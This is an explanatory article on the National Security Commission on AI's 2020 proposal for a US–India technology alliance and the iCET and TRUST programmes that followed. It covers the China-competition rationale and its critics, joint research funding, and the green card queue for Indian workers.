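# The US–India Strategic Tech Alliance Proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

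## The Commission's proposal and the iCET initiative that followed

The US–India Strategic Tech Alliance (UISTA) was a proposed formal partnership between the United States and India on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent US federal body, recommended it in October 2020. The two governments never set up anything under that name, but in January 2023 they began a programme that closely resembles it, the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). TRUST replaced iCET in February 2025 and was still active in September 2026.

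Congress set up the Commission in 2018 and gave it 15 members from technology, business, universities and the security services. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the Commission's mandate was to make recommendations to the President and Congress, so it relied on others in government to act on its proposals. The government technology trade publication FedScoop called the Commission "influential" in its article *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*.

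### The October 2020 proposal

The alliance was the ninth of eleven recommendations on working with other countries. The Commission wanted the United States to "center its Indo-Pacific relationships around India", as part of a regional strategy focused on emerging technology, against a background of shared concern about China. The State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs would establish the alliance together, with the US Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce taking part.

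It would have worked on two levels. At periodic high-level meetings the two sides would agree a strategy for emerging technology and the Indo-Pacific, and the first of these meetings would also fix an agenda. Regular working groups would then turn the agenda into projects. The Commission listed the following work for them:

- advanced joint research and development projects around AI;
- exchanges of talent, and the flow of talent between the two countries;
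- innovation policy, including investment in emerging technology and the alignment of export controls, investment screening and intellectual property rights;
- AI for societal applications;
- AI to counter disinformation.

The Commission's proposed alliance was a standing dialogue with working groups, not a treaty or a promise of mutual defence. A separate recommendation dealt with formal agreements on military AI. It covered India, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam, and built on the Quad, the security dialogue of the United States, India, Japan and Australia. Some of the neighbouring recommendations asked for money, such as $1 million a year to help small companies join in international standards work. The Commission addressed the India proposal to the executive branch alone, with no budget or draft law, so the alliance was easy to start without Congress but also easy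 to ignore.

The Commission's 2020 list for India omits compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that AI systems need) and chip supply chains, two subjects that later came to dominate US–India technology talks. The Commission wrote about both in an annex to the same document, a "Blueprint for AI Cooperation" with partner countries in general. The annex gave semiconductor manufacturing as the prime example of a supply chain that left the United States exposed, and it proposed joint export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. On compute, it proposed pooled data stores and cloud facilities for researchers, which the Commission thought would be most useful to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries that does not include India.

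### What changed in the final report of March 2021

The Commission made its full recommendation for the alliance five months before its better-known final report. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported on a "formal tech alliance" in a dispatch from Washington dated 14 October.

By March 2021 the proposed alliance had a smaller role in the Commission's plans. *US must win AI game, partner with allies like India*, an article about the final report on the Indian news site ThePrint, describes the alliance as one of two "important dialogues" on which a larger Emerging Technology Coalition should build. The other was presumably the dialogue with the European Union that the Commission had also recommended in 2020. The coalition would be a US-led group of democracies. Its members would agree on how to design and use new technologies, and would offer other countries an alternative to Chinese digital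 infrastructure.

NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the Commission's own summary of the chapter, lists seven areas in which the coalition should bring its members' policies into line:

- technical standards and norms;
- joint research;
- the defence of democracy and human rights against censorship and surveillance;
- data sharing;
- the promotion and protection of innovation, which covers export controls, investment screening and supply chains;
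- AI talent;
- a shared programme of digital aid to other countries.

The summary includes most of the 2020 work list for India, but not the alliance itself. India had gone from being the centre of a regional strategy to being one part of a multilateral one.

In 2020 the Commission also promised a "deep dive assessment" of the alliance for its final report. *Appendices and Blueprints*, NSCAI's list of that report's supporting papers, has no entry for India. The blueprints follow the report's chapters, so anything further on the alliance would belong in the blueprint for Chapter 15, which covers international technology policy as a whole.

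The 2020 plan put the State Department in charge, but the Commission's final report found that the department had "no clear lead for emerging technology policy" and that partner governments often did not know whom to call.

### How the two governments built iCET

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced iCET in May 2022. In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) write that the US National Security Council and India's National Security Council Secretariat run the programme, with the State Department and the Ministry of External Affairs in support. They credit this "uncommon stewardship" with making the programme nimble. One of their examples is the US chipmaker Micron's decision to build a plant in Gujarat. They call coordination between the two bodies "crucial" to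 that unusually quick result.

The two National Security Advisors, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held the first iCET meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. According to the White House fact sheet, the American participants included the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation, and the Indian participants included the chairman of the space agency, the director general of the defence research organisation and the government's principal scientific adviser. The day before, the officials had met more than 40 chief executives, university presidents and other prominent figures at a round table. The two sides agreed on a standing mechanism to deal with regulatory barriers and the movement of business people and skilled workers.

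Sullivan and Doval planned to meet again in New Delhi later in 2023, but the meeting did not take place until 17 June 2024. Their deputies, Jonathan Finer and Vikram Misri, held a mid-term review in December 2023. The governments had first planned it for September, according to the chronology in Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group*. The deputies added biotechnology, critical minerals, digital connectivity and advanced materials to the programme. At the June meeting, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024), Sullivan and Doval welcomed a new three-way technology dialogue with South Korea and continuing work with Australia and Japan through the Quad.

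The table sets the Commission's design beside the programme as it ran under Biden.

| | The Commission's proposal (2020) | iCET (2023 to early 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs | The two National Security Councils, with the foreign ministries in support |
| Other US participants | Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce | Departments of Defense and Commerce, NASA, National Science Foundation, National Space Council |
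| Rhythm | Periodic high-level meetings, regular working groups | Advisors' meetings in January 2023 and June 2024, deputies' review in December 2023 |
| Business | No stated role in the alliance | Round tables with executives at both main meetings |
| Fields | AI research and applications, talent, investment, export controls, investment screening, intellectual property, disinformation | Defence production, space, chips, telecoms, quantum, AI, high-performance computing, biotechnology, critical minerals, clean energy, talent, trade barriers |

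The Commission's proposal and iCET overlap in research, talent and export controls. They differ most in the place they give AI, which was the reason for the Commission's proposal, though it also covered other technologies, but only one field among a dozen in iCET. The June 2024 fact sheet has a section on "Quantum, Artificial Intelligence, and High-Performance Computing", and the only item in it that mentions AI by name is a competition run by an older US–India science fund. Other sections include some AI work, such as a grant for joint research on machine learning and a military awareness product from General Atomics and the Indian start-up 114ai. Still, a reader of the fact sheets alone would take iCET for a programme about defence, space and industry. Neither fact sheet mentions disinformation, investment screening or intellectual property, which were all on the Commission's list.

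Fact sheets of this kind are good evidence of who attended and what the governments wanted to be seen doing, but weaker evidence of results. Chaudhuri and Bhandari, who talked to some of the negotiators, report political pressure to "pad" such texts, though they found nothing false in them. In October 2024 they judged that iCET was delivering, but noted that its long list of goals strained both governments' capacity and that people around the programme had begun to talk of "iCET fatigue".

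### Did the Commission's proposal lead to iCET?

The argument that the Commission's proposal influenced iCET rests on timing and similarity. The Commission gave its final report to Biden and Congress fourteen months before the announcement of iCET, so policymakers had access to the proposal. Both designs combine meetings of senior officials with practical projects, and they cover several of the same fields.

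The documents offer no further evidence that the proposal led to iCET. Neither White House fact sheet mentions the Commission. The Commission's successor organisation is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), whose president, Ylli Bajraktari, was the Commission's executive director. In February 2026, SCSP and the think tank Observer Research Foundation America (ORF America) published a plan for US–India technology cooperation. The *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026) opens with a quotation from a 2023 magazine article that Bajraktari co-wrote on the two countries and goes on to the government programmes then under way, but it does not cite the 2020 proposal. This omission is perhaps more telling than those in the fact sheets, because SCSP would have the most reason to claim credit.

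iCET also had other origins. Chaudhuri and Bhandari trace the thinking behind it to the early 2000s, when the two countries set out to remake their relations. They concluded from meetings with officials in the second half of 2022, while the programme was taking shape, that its designers wanted to restart stalled agreements as much as to make new ones. Some of the large deals under the iCET label predate the Biden administration.

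The Commission built on the same earlier cooperation. Its 2020 text refers to the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum of 2000, the science and technology agreement of 2005, India's status as a Major Defense Partner, the "2+2" meetings of foreign and defence ministers that began in 2018, and growing support for the Quad. Two groups of officials who start from the same agreements and share the same worries about China will come up with similar plans whether or not one has read the other's.

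The differences in design are also weak evidence that iCET was not based on the Commission's proposal. Someone working from the Commission's text would have been unlikely to add jet engines and astronaut training, or to design a programme that the State Department did not lead. The table shows clear similarities between the proposal and iCET. The proposal may have led to iCET, but this is unproven.

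### TRUST

Trump and Modi announced TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology", during Modi's visit to the United States on 13 February 2025. Carnegie India treats it as a new name for iCET on the same foundations. TRUST still involves governments, universities and companies, and covers much the same fields: defence, AI, chips, quantum technology, biotechnology, energy and space. It puts more emphasis on verified suppliers and on protecting sensitive technology. AI also became a higher priority, since the two leaders promised a joint roadmap for AI infrastructure by the end of 2025.

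TRUST has had a lower profile than iCET. Carnegie India's chronology lists no TRUST review meeting in the year after its launch, when a tariff dispute took up much of the US–India relationship. For iCET, it lists two meetings of the National Security Advisors and a review by their deputies.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, met the top civil servant of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in Washington to discuss chips, AI and critical minerals, according to *India, US discuss deeper cooperation in semiconductors, AI and critical minerals* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS. A day after that report, Helberg cited TRUST as a basis for further work, according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). In September the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, launched a TRUST Fellowship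 for researchers, backed in part by Indian philanthropists, according to IANS's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026). Days later Gor explained on social media what TRUST covers, as reported in Amar Ujala's *क्या है ट्रस्ट* (2026) ("What is TRUST?").

So the name was in use and had projects under it. All the Americans speaking for it in these reports are from the State Department, which the Commission had wanted to lead. On the Indian side, though, the technology ministry came to the June talks.

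### What the Commission's successor still asks for

The compact that SCSP and ORF America published in February 2026 is the closest thing to an update of the 2020 proposal. It came out of a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which serving officials meet with business people and outside experts. More than 120 experts took part over four days in Washington and Delhi. Many of the contributors came from companies, including AMD, Microsoft Research India, Tata Consultancy Services and Mahindra, and many of the 18 recommendations, which are grouped under four "pillars", would make it easier to invest or sell.

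On applications, SCSP and its partner mainly ask for a US–India AI Coalition of officials, companies and national laboratories, which would choose AI uses worth developing together, run pilot projects and promote the results in other countries. The US Secretary of Commerce and India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology would chair it. This is the third proposal in six years for who should run the partnership, after the foreign ministries in 2020 and the security councils in 2023. SCSP and its partner also want the two countries to share warnings of AI-related cyber threats in real time and to test AI in joint military exercises. A portal would let American companies add security services to India's public digital systems for identity, payments and documents.

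The compact's infrastructure pillar covers compute and chips, which were absent from the 2020 work list. The two governments would put together packages of data centres, cloud services and AI models for export to third countries, coordinate their semiconductor policies, and pool public finance for AI infrastructure. India would create a single office for land, water, power and construction permits, with a fast track for projects that involve trusted US partners. It would also improve its rules on foreign investment and export controls. The most unusual proposal is for US firms to refurbish AI chips that are three to five years old, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and sell them to India for schools, farming and other uses that do not need the newest chips.

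Under the compact's talent pillar, the US Department of Labor would work with India's Ministry of Education on a yearly forecast of the AI skills that both countries need. The two countries would then create common certificates for AI workers, and the compact raises the possibility of linking these to visas. They would also share a network for training and apprenticeships. An "accelerator" for joint research would combine grants, start-up capital and rules on intellectual property, on the model of the BIRD Foundation, a US–Israeli fund for industrial research. The Commission had put joint research and talent at the top of its list in 2020, and its successor was still calling for new institutions to support them.

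The policy requests include a standing council of the two national standards bodies, which would work towards mutual recognition of tests so that a system certified in one country could be sold in the other. Negotiators would write rules for sharing datasets and for ownership of what the two sides develop together. A publicity campaign would try to build public support for AI. The last of the 18 requests is a single website where companies could find both governments' rules on export controls, investment screening and intellectual property. In 2020, the Commission had wanted the two governments to align these same three sets of rules.

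## The argument that India can help the United States compete with China

The case for a technology alliance with India was largely a case about China. The Commission never set it out in one place, but its October 2020 recommendation and its March 2021 final report together contain four steps:

1. The United States cannot match China's technological ambitions alone.
2. India is a large democracy with a great deal of technical talent.
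3. India itself faces Chinese pressure, on its border and in its networks.
4. The United States should therefore put India at the centre of its technology policy in the Indo-Pacific.

The first step comes from Chapter 15 of the final report. NSCAI argued there that like-minded countries have to work together because authoritarian rivals, above all China, challenge them in five ways:

- They compete with US and other Western technology firms for market share around the world.
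- China gains influence over countries that rely on technology and infrastructure from China.
- Authoritarian governments can tighten their control with digital tools that are easy to get.
- Governments elsewhere may give in to the temptation to use such tools in ways that weaken democracy.
- The democracies may lose their cohesion as a bloc that can shape technical norms and standards.

India is plausibly relevant to every item on this list, because it is a huge market for technology and a democracy that often speaks for developing countries. The Commission did not, however, go through the list with India in mind.

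The Commission gave its reasons for choosing India in about a page of the 2020 recommendation. It pointed to India's size, its democratic government and its membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for AI policy. It also credited India with domestic technological expertise "unlike any other". The main figure it cited for this was that Indians received over 70% of the H-1B visas (the main US work visa for skilled foreigners) issued each year. This is odd evidence of domestic expertise, since it counts people who work in the United States. On China, the Commission wrote that India faced "immediate threats to its territorial and cyberspace integrity".

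The Commission concluded that "alignment between the two nations is clear". The argument works only if the two countries want the same thing and India has something that matters in the competition with China, and the Commission examined neither point at length.

### Chinese pressure on India

The Commission had good reason to say that India was under pressure from China. Indian and Chinese troops had fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in June 2020, four months before the recommendation. According to Madan (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the clash undercut the belief in India that trade and border agreements would restrain China. It also weakened those who wanted to avoid closer ties with the United States for fear of provoking Beijing. Indian policymakers now see their technological links with China more as a vulnerability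 than as an opportunity.

The Indian government banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and has effectively kept the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks. China has put pressure on India in turn. Chhabra (2026), who helped design iCET on the staff of the US National Security Council, lists examples in *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*. Chinese customs held up German tunnel-boring machines on their way to Indian building projects. In January 2025 China restricted the movement of specialists and equipment for making the newest iPhones in India, and by July hundreds of Chinese engineers had left the Indian factories of Apple's supplier Foxconn. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for rare-earth magnets, and the resulting delays of 45 days or more threatened Indian production lines.

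China's magnet rules applied worldwide, so not all of this was aimed at India. Madan also reports the restrictions on magnets and tunnelling machines, and adds fertilisers to the list.

India's dependence on China gives it reason both to find other suppliers and to be careful. China is one of India's largest trading partners and supplies parts and know-how that Indian factories need, and India's trade deficit with China has grown.

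### What each government wants

Chaudhuri and Bhandari found that some Americans judge iCET by whether India can help the United States win a technology race with China. Indians mainly want it to support economic development, start the manufacture of strategic technologies and connect the two countries' engineers and companies. Senior staff in the US Congress have begun to ask what more India could do for the programme. The two sides measure progress against different goals, which has probably added to the "iCET fatigue". The evidence is suggestive at best, because the question of whether India can help win the race comes from one unnamed analyst.

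India's policy of strategic autonomy, under which it works with several powers without binding itself to an alliance with any, both limits and encourages cooperation with the United States. According to Madan, Indian policymakers regard China as a major constraint on their freedom to make decisions, and they want an Asia with several centres of power instead of one dominated by China. This gives them a reason to work with the United States. The Commission cited a column in which the Indian analyst C. Raja Mohan wrote that strategic autonomy was now about coping with China.

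But the same policy keeps India in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include China and Russia, and India opposes Western sanctions. In February 2026 it approved the purchase of 288 more missiles for its Russian S-400 air defence system, according to *Repairing the Breach*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Curtis, Martyn and Gupta, 2026). Yet India has little interest in an anti-Western bloc. In 2025 it turned down a Chinese and Russian proposal to revive meetings of the three countries' leaders.

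Lalwani reasonably argues in *U.S.-India Divergence and Convergence* that the United States and India agree on resisting Chinese dominance of Asia and on closer technological cooperation, but differ on how to pursue these aims and on the values behind them. This is enough agreement to support projects that benefit both countries, such as supply chains outside China, but it does not give India a reason to do things that help only the United States.

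### Would India side with the United States?

Ashley Tellis, a former US policymaker and long a leading advocate of closer ties with India, made the best-known case against expecting too much. In *America's Bad Bet on India*, Tellis (2023) argued that American presidents since George W. Bush have built up India's capabilities on the assumption that this would automatically help against China. He expected India to stay out of any US conflict with China that did not threaten India's own security, partly because of its "significant weaknesses compared with China" (quoted in Drezner, *Whither India?*). He later told the magazine Foreign Policy that the headline was "melodramatic" and overstated his argument.

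Tellis's position had changed less than the headline suggests. *New Delhi Remains Washington's Best Hope in Asia* (Tellis and Blackwill 2019) had already advised the United States to pursue common interests "without expecting an alliance of any kind". *From the India Dividend to a Bad Bet*, a commentary from the Swedish think tank ISDP, notes that in 2019 Tellis dismissed complaints about the lack of an alliance as "off the mark". By 2023 he was warning people who still seemed to expect one.

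Most of the replies accept that India will make no such promise but deny that this matters much. Staniland (2023), in *2 recent pieces on Indian grand strategy*, shares some of the scepticism about how closely the two countries will align, but doubts that the bet depends on it. Foreign Affairs' *America's Best Bet in the Indo-Pacific*, a reply to Tellis, argues that India's population, army and economy make it uniquely able to counterbalance China. Diplomatic Courier's *Clear-eyed realism is strengthening the U.S.-India alliance* says that without India the US Indo-Pacific strategy "reduces to a Pacific strategy". Presumably a strong India would be useful even if it stayed out of a war in East Asia, because China would still have to plan for a capable neighbour to its south.

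Chhabra's version of the argument fits technology best because it relies on choices India can make without fighting. He says India will not become a treaty ally, but calls it the most important "swing state" in the technology competition because its choices of suppliers, standards, export rules and networks over the next decade will affect which country's technology the region uses.

These replies seem right for a technology alliance. The Commission sought research projects, exchanges and aligned rules with India, and a research project can succeed or fail regardless of what India would do in a war over Taiwan. Tellis's argument matters more where the United States gives something up. US officials who release sensitive technology because they expect loyalty in return may be disappointed. His argument also counts against the Commission's larger aim of centring US relationships in the region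 on India rather than on Japan and Australia, which are treaty allies.

Chhabra reports that some Indians expect the United States to strike a "G2" bargain with China and leave India out, and that Americans have a similar worry about India.

### What India has to offer

Figures more recent than the Commission's visa statistic are mixed. Nearly a fifth of the world's chip design engineers work in India, according to Curtis and colleagues. The country also has more than 1,800 "global capability centres", where multinational companies do research, engineering and back-office work, and US firms run over half of them. More than 65% of the population is under 35, and the government recently launched a programme to teach AI skills to a million young people.

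Much of this talent already works for American companies without an alliance, so it is less obvious what a government programme could add. The figures also count people and offices, which makes them a poor guide to the quality of India's AI research.

India is weak at the technological frontier. Chhabra, one of the partnership's firmest supporters, told the hearing that the AI gap between India and China is widening and that India is "unlikely to compete on development anytime soon". Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, calls Indian research budgets "meager" and leaves open whether India can build a language model to rival American or Chinese ones. India is even further behind in chip manufacturing: in early 2026 it had one commercial factory under construction, and Chhabra put China's number at more than 40.

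Chhabra thinks India matters for a different reason, as a place to use AI. It has 1.4 billion people and large unmet needs in health, farming, education and public services. A country that worked out how to bring AI diagnosis to 800 million rural Indians, or crop advice to 150 million farmers, could in effect set the standard for the developing world. This forecast is plausible, but the argument differs from that of the Commission, which put joint research first on its list. In Chhabra's account, India would contribute mostly users, data and engineers who build applications, while the most advanced models would come from the United States.

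### The 2025 tariffs and the thaw with China

In August 2025 President Trump raised US tariffs on Indian exports to 50%, one of the highest rates for any country. Half was a general "reciprocal" tariff and half was a penalty for buying Russian oil. Relations were already poor. After a four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May, Trump had claimed credit for the ceasefire, but Indian officials disputed his role. In June he hosted Pakistan's army chief at the White House. Tellis called the result the sharpest crisis since the US sanctions over India's nuclear tests in 1998, according to New India Abroad's *From strategic altruism to strain*.

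Curtis and colleagues write that India went back to hedging, building closer ties with Europe, the Middle East and Russia and seeking "greater accommodation with China".

The thaw between India and China began before the tariffs. Modi met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2024 after a gap of five years, and the two governments announced that their troops had separated at the contested points on the border. Madan traces India's motives to the spring and summer of that year, when it wanted to prevent another clash and gain time to build up its strength, and did not know how the next US president would deal with China.

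Direct flights have since resumed, Modi has visited China, and India invited China to the AI Impact Summit it hosted in February 2026. Madan calls this "more of a tactical thaw than a strategic reset". Troops have not returned to their pre-2020 positions, and India is reluctant to lift its restrictions on Chinese technology. The thaw therefore does little to weaken the Commission's claim that India worries about China. The tariffs cast more doubt on the Commission's assumption that the United States would continue to treat India as a priority.

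Some cooperation continued during the tariff dispute. The two defence ministers renewed a ten-year defence agreement in October 2025. Curtis and colleagues count a combined $67.5 billion invested by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in Indian AI and data centre projects, and the pace of investment increased during the dispute. But talks on the sale of six more American patrol aircraft to India halted over the tariffs and resumed only after the two governments agreed on trade terms.

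### The trade agreement and relations in late 2026

The governments announced a trade deal on 2 February 2026 and published a framework for it on 6 February. The United States would cut its reciprocal tariff on Indian goods to 18% and drop the penalty over Russian oil. India would reduce its tariffs on US industrial goods, and said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, metals and technology over five years. According to Chhabra, India also agreed to reduce its purchases of Russian oil, which had made up at least a third of its crude imports in 2025.

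Curtis and colleagues write that India and the United States signed an interim deal in February. But Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reports that in November India was still waiting for the United States to settle its wider tariff policy before signing. The February text is best seen as an outline.

The US ambassador said in June that only the last 1% of the trade deal remained, according to India TV News' *Sergio Gor claims India-US trade deal nearing finish line* (2026). In mid-November, though, India still wanted better tariff terms than Vietnam and Bangladesh, and the two sides were still negotiating access for farm goods, according to Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026). EconoTimes's *India-U.S. Trade Deal Nears Completion, Jaishankar Says, With No Date* (2026) reported that India's foreign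 minister, S. Jaishankar, said most issues were settled and many of the remaining changes had come from the American side. Negotiators began another round in New Delhi on 30 November, according to IANS's *India, US resume trade negotiations amid push to conclude deal* (2026). INDIA New England News' *India-US Trade Agreement Nears Completion as Negotiations Continue* (2026) reported that the talks were at an advanced stage but not finished the next day.

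A more encouraging sign came on 17 November, when the leaders of the Quad countries met in Manila for the first time in more than two years. They promised to work together on AI and critical supply chains and announced a business forum in Mumbai for early 2027. Dasgupta (2026), in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’*, reports that experts found the plans for AI and critical minerals vague, and saw risks in Trump's transactional style and in each member's trade with China. In March, Curtis and colleagues had predicted that relations would improve somewhat but not return to the heights of the Biden years, and events since then fit that prediction.

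### Market or partner

The Commission also appealed to shared values, as it wanted democracies to write the rules for new technology together. Xavier thinks Trump is unlikely to care about coalitions of democracies or multilateral principles for AI, and expects a narrower partnership that treats India "as a tech market". US policy gives this view some support. According to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up exports of what his administration calls the "American AI stack", from chips and servers to models and applications.

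Chhabra sees no conflict here. In his view, American companies that operate at scale in India bring American standards with them and earn the revenue they need to compete with Chinese firms. That may well be right, but buying American systems gives India no say in the rules for them, and Xavier writes that India has long insisted on full participation in making such rules.

Xavier also criticizes India's government for shutting down the internet more often than almost any other and for sometimes siding with China and Russia in United Nations talks on cybercrime. One of the Commission's five challenges was governments' use of digital tools in ways that weaken democracy, and on this evidence India's government sometimes does this. Even so, Xavier considers Indian technology policy much closer to that of other democracies than to China's. He cites, among other examples, a 2017 ruling in which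 India's Supreme Court made privacy a constitutional right and so limited what the government could do with its national identity system.

### The objection from Pakistan

Pakistani critics worry about how the partnership will affect the balance of power in South Asia, and its success would give them more reason to worry. ISSI's *US-India Strategic Tech Alliance (UISTA)*, a brief from a think tank in Islamabad, describes the Commission's proposal as a plan for emerging technologies "for defense and security purposes". Aatif, in *What does US-India tech coupling mean for Pakistan?*, accepts that Pakistan may not be the main target of iCET, but argues that India's technological rise will still upset strategic stability in the region. *Indo-US Strategic Alignment in the Indo-Pacific*, an article in the journal of Pakistan's National Defence University, similarly argues that the partnership increases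 the prospect of conflict by raising India's power and status relative to Pakistan's.

Ali writes in *Where US sees India as an Indo-Pacific security provider* that Pakistan could respond to American arms and military technology for India with nuclear-powered submarines, hypersonic missiles and more fissile material for weapons.

The critics leave out the other outside powers that affect the military balance between India and Pakistan. China has strengthened Pakistan's conventional and nuclear forces for years, as Madan points out. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India relied heavily on Russian fighter aircraft and air defences, according to Chhabra, though American technology could matter more in future. The objection applies most strongly to the jet engines and drones that came under the iCET label, and only weakly to fellowships or joint research on farming. The Commission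 did not mention Pakistan in its recommendation.

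## Joint research and the movement of skilled workers

The Commission's 2020 work list for India includes joint AI research projects and the flow of talent between the two countries. The governments made a small start on the research, but since 2025 the United States has made it harder for skilled Indians to come.

In its final report, the Commission also proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, where researchers from democratic countries would work together, and it saw a role for India in it. The institute was apparently never created. None of the White House fact sheets on India from 2023 and 2024 mentions it, and the joint research that took place went through existing agencies.

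### How the research channel works

American and Indian scientists were already working together before iCET. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported in early 2023 that it had put over $146 million into collaborative research with India in the previous five years. At the first iCET meeting in January 2023, the NSF and the Indian government agreed on a simpler procedure for joint research.

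Under NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Collaborative Proposals*, an American and an Indian team write one joint proposal for a project with India's Department of Science and Technology (DST). NSF has outside experts review it. DST checks that the Indian scientists are eligible and have a proper role, and its officials may watch the review, but they do not hold a second one, so researchers no longer have to win two separate competitions for the same project. If the proposal succeeds, NSF pays the American team and DST pays the Indian team.

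The NSF set aside no extra money for joint proposals, which had to compete with all others in three existing programmes, on computer science, cybersecurity and cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by networked software), and only in the class for small projects. This protects quality, but it meant the NSF gave no preference to work with India. The offer was open until the NSF archived the guidelines, which it has since done.

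### How much money went to AI

| Projects | Announced | US and Indian money combined | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 additions to existing projects (NSF and DST) | August 2022 | About $6 million | AI among several fields |
| 11 new projects (NSF and DST) | June and September 2024 | Just over $5 million | Machine learning among several fields |
| 12 new projects (NSF and India's technology ministry) | September 2024 | Nearly $10 million | AI not among the listed fields |
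| 17 grants from a joint endowment fund | 2024 | Just over $2 million | 11 AI projects, about $1.3 million |

The often-quoted figure of nearly $5 million for a first group of awards comes from the White House fact sheet of June 2024. Three months later, the White House listed 11 awards from the same two agencies, worth just over $5 million, and gave the same examples of their subjects. These are presumably the same awards, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

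The 35 projects from 2022 do not really belong to iCET, because the NSF invited applications for them in February of that year, three months before Biden and Modi announced the initiative. The White House still listed them among the achievements of Modi's state visit in June 2023. The projects were also small. The NSF's share was $2.8 million, according to NSF's *Facilitating US-India bilateral research collaborations*, or an average of $80,000 per project. The combined total comes from India Education Diary's *IIT Delhi's Technology Innovation Hub IHFC Gets 12 Projects*.

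Without them, the governments awarded about $17 million. The only part that clearly went to AI is the 11 endowment fund grants of nearly $120,000 each, described in The Tribune's *11 Artificial Intelligence, 6 quantum projects get $2 million in research grants*. Even if all 11 NSF and DST projects were about machine learning, the AI total would be under $7 million.

For comparison, India alone committed nearly $430 million over five years to its national programme on cyber-physical systems, which funds research hubs in AI, data science and related fields. That programme covers more than AI, but it is about 25 times the size of all the joint awards combined. The largest research commitments in the June 2023 fact sheet are outside AI. India approved $318 million for a gravitational-wave observatory in the country and is contributing $140 million in equipment and work to a particle accelerator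 at Fermilab, near Chicago.

A private project in that fact sheet sounds most like what the Commission had in mind. Google's research centre in Bengaluru was building models for over 100 Indian languages and working with the Indian Institute of Science to release speech data that others could use to train AI.

### The Global Challenges Institute

The largest sum promised for joint research was for a US–India Global Challenges Institute, a network of universities. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the council of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) agreed to establish the institute and "seek support" for it, according to the AAU's *AAU, Indian Research Universities Agree to Establish Indo-U.S. Global Challenges Institute*.

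In June 2024 the White House wrote of "unlocking" more than $90 million in American and Indian government money for the institute over five years. By September the two governments planned only to "mobilize up to" that amount, and were still "identifying options" for carrying out a statement of intent from June. Neither month's fact sheet lists a grant. The $90 million is therefore best read as a target, and doesn't belong in a total with the $17 million that the agencies awarded. The institute's named subjects were chips, farming, clean energy and health, with AI at most included under "other critical and emerging technologies".

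Some universities fund joint research with their own money. New York University's engineering school and IIT Kanpur offer up to seven pairs of researchers $20,000 for the American side and 1.5 million rupees for the Indian side, mostly for travel, in the hope that they will later win NSF and DST funding. A joint centre of Ohio State and IIT Bombay gave nearly $380,000 to six teams in its third round of awards, according to Ohio State University's *Frontier Center awards funding to six projects*.

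### Research after 2025

When Trump and Modi met in February 2025, the NSF signed a new agreement with India's recently created national research foundation. The agreement covers chips, machine learning and intelligent transport, according to New Kerala's *ANRF, US National Science Foundation tie up to foster India* (2025). Within months, the Trump administration had asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, and the agency had cancelled over a thousand existing grants. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026, but the agency was unlikely to put new money into foreign partnerships under such pressure.

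The channel did survive. In July 2026 the NSF awarded $528,137 to a computer scientist at the University of Memphis for a three-year project with India's technology ministry on sensors for breeding soybeans, according to IANS's *US, India join hands on soybean AI research* (2026). The endowment fund also opened a new competition under TRUST and Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. The Department of Science & Technology's *Call for Proposals on Building U.S.-India Partnerships to Drive Innovation* lists its subjects as critical minerals and quantum technology. Critical minerals replaced AI, which the fund's previous competition had covered along with quantum technology.

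### Why Indians wait so long for permanent residence

The Commission's main figure on talent was that Indians received over 70% of H-1B visas. This came from a government report for 2019 that counts approved petitions, including renewals. An H-1B visa normally lasts up to six years, but workers waiting for permanent residence (a "green card") can keep renewing it. Indians renew more often because they wait far longer than almost anyone else, so their high share is partly a result of the green card queue that the Commission was worried about.

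The queue comes from a limit on each country. US law provides about 140,000 green cards a year for workers, and their spouses and children count towards the total. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7%, regardless of its population. The category for workers with advanced degrees has about 40,000 green cards a year, so India's share is about 2,800.

Suppose 10,000 Indian workers qualify in this category in one year, each with a spouse and one child. They need 30,000 green cards, which would take almost 11 years to issue at 2,800 a year. If another 10,000 families join every year, the queue grows by 27,200 people annually, and a family that joins at the start of the fifth year would wait about 39 years. A country that sends 900 such families a year needs only 2,700 green cards and has no queue. In practice, the Indian queue moves somewhat faster because Indians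 can also get green cards that other countries leave unused.

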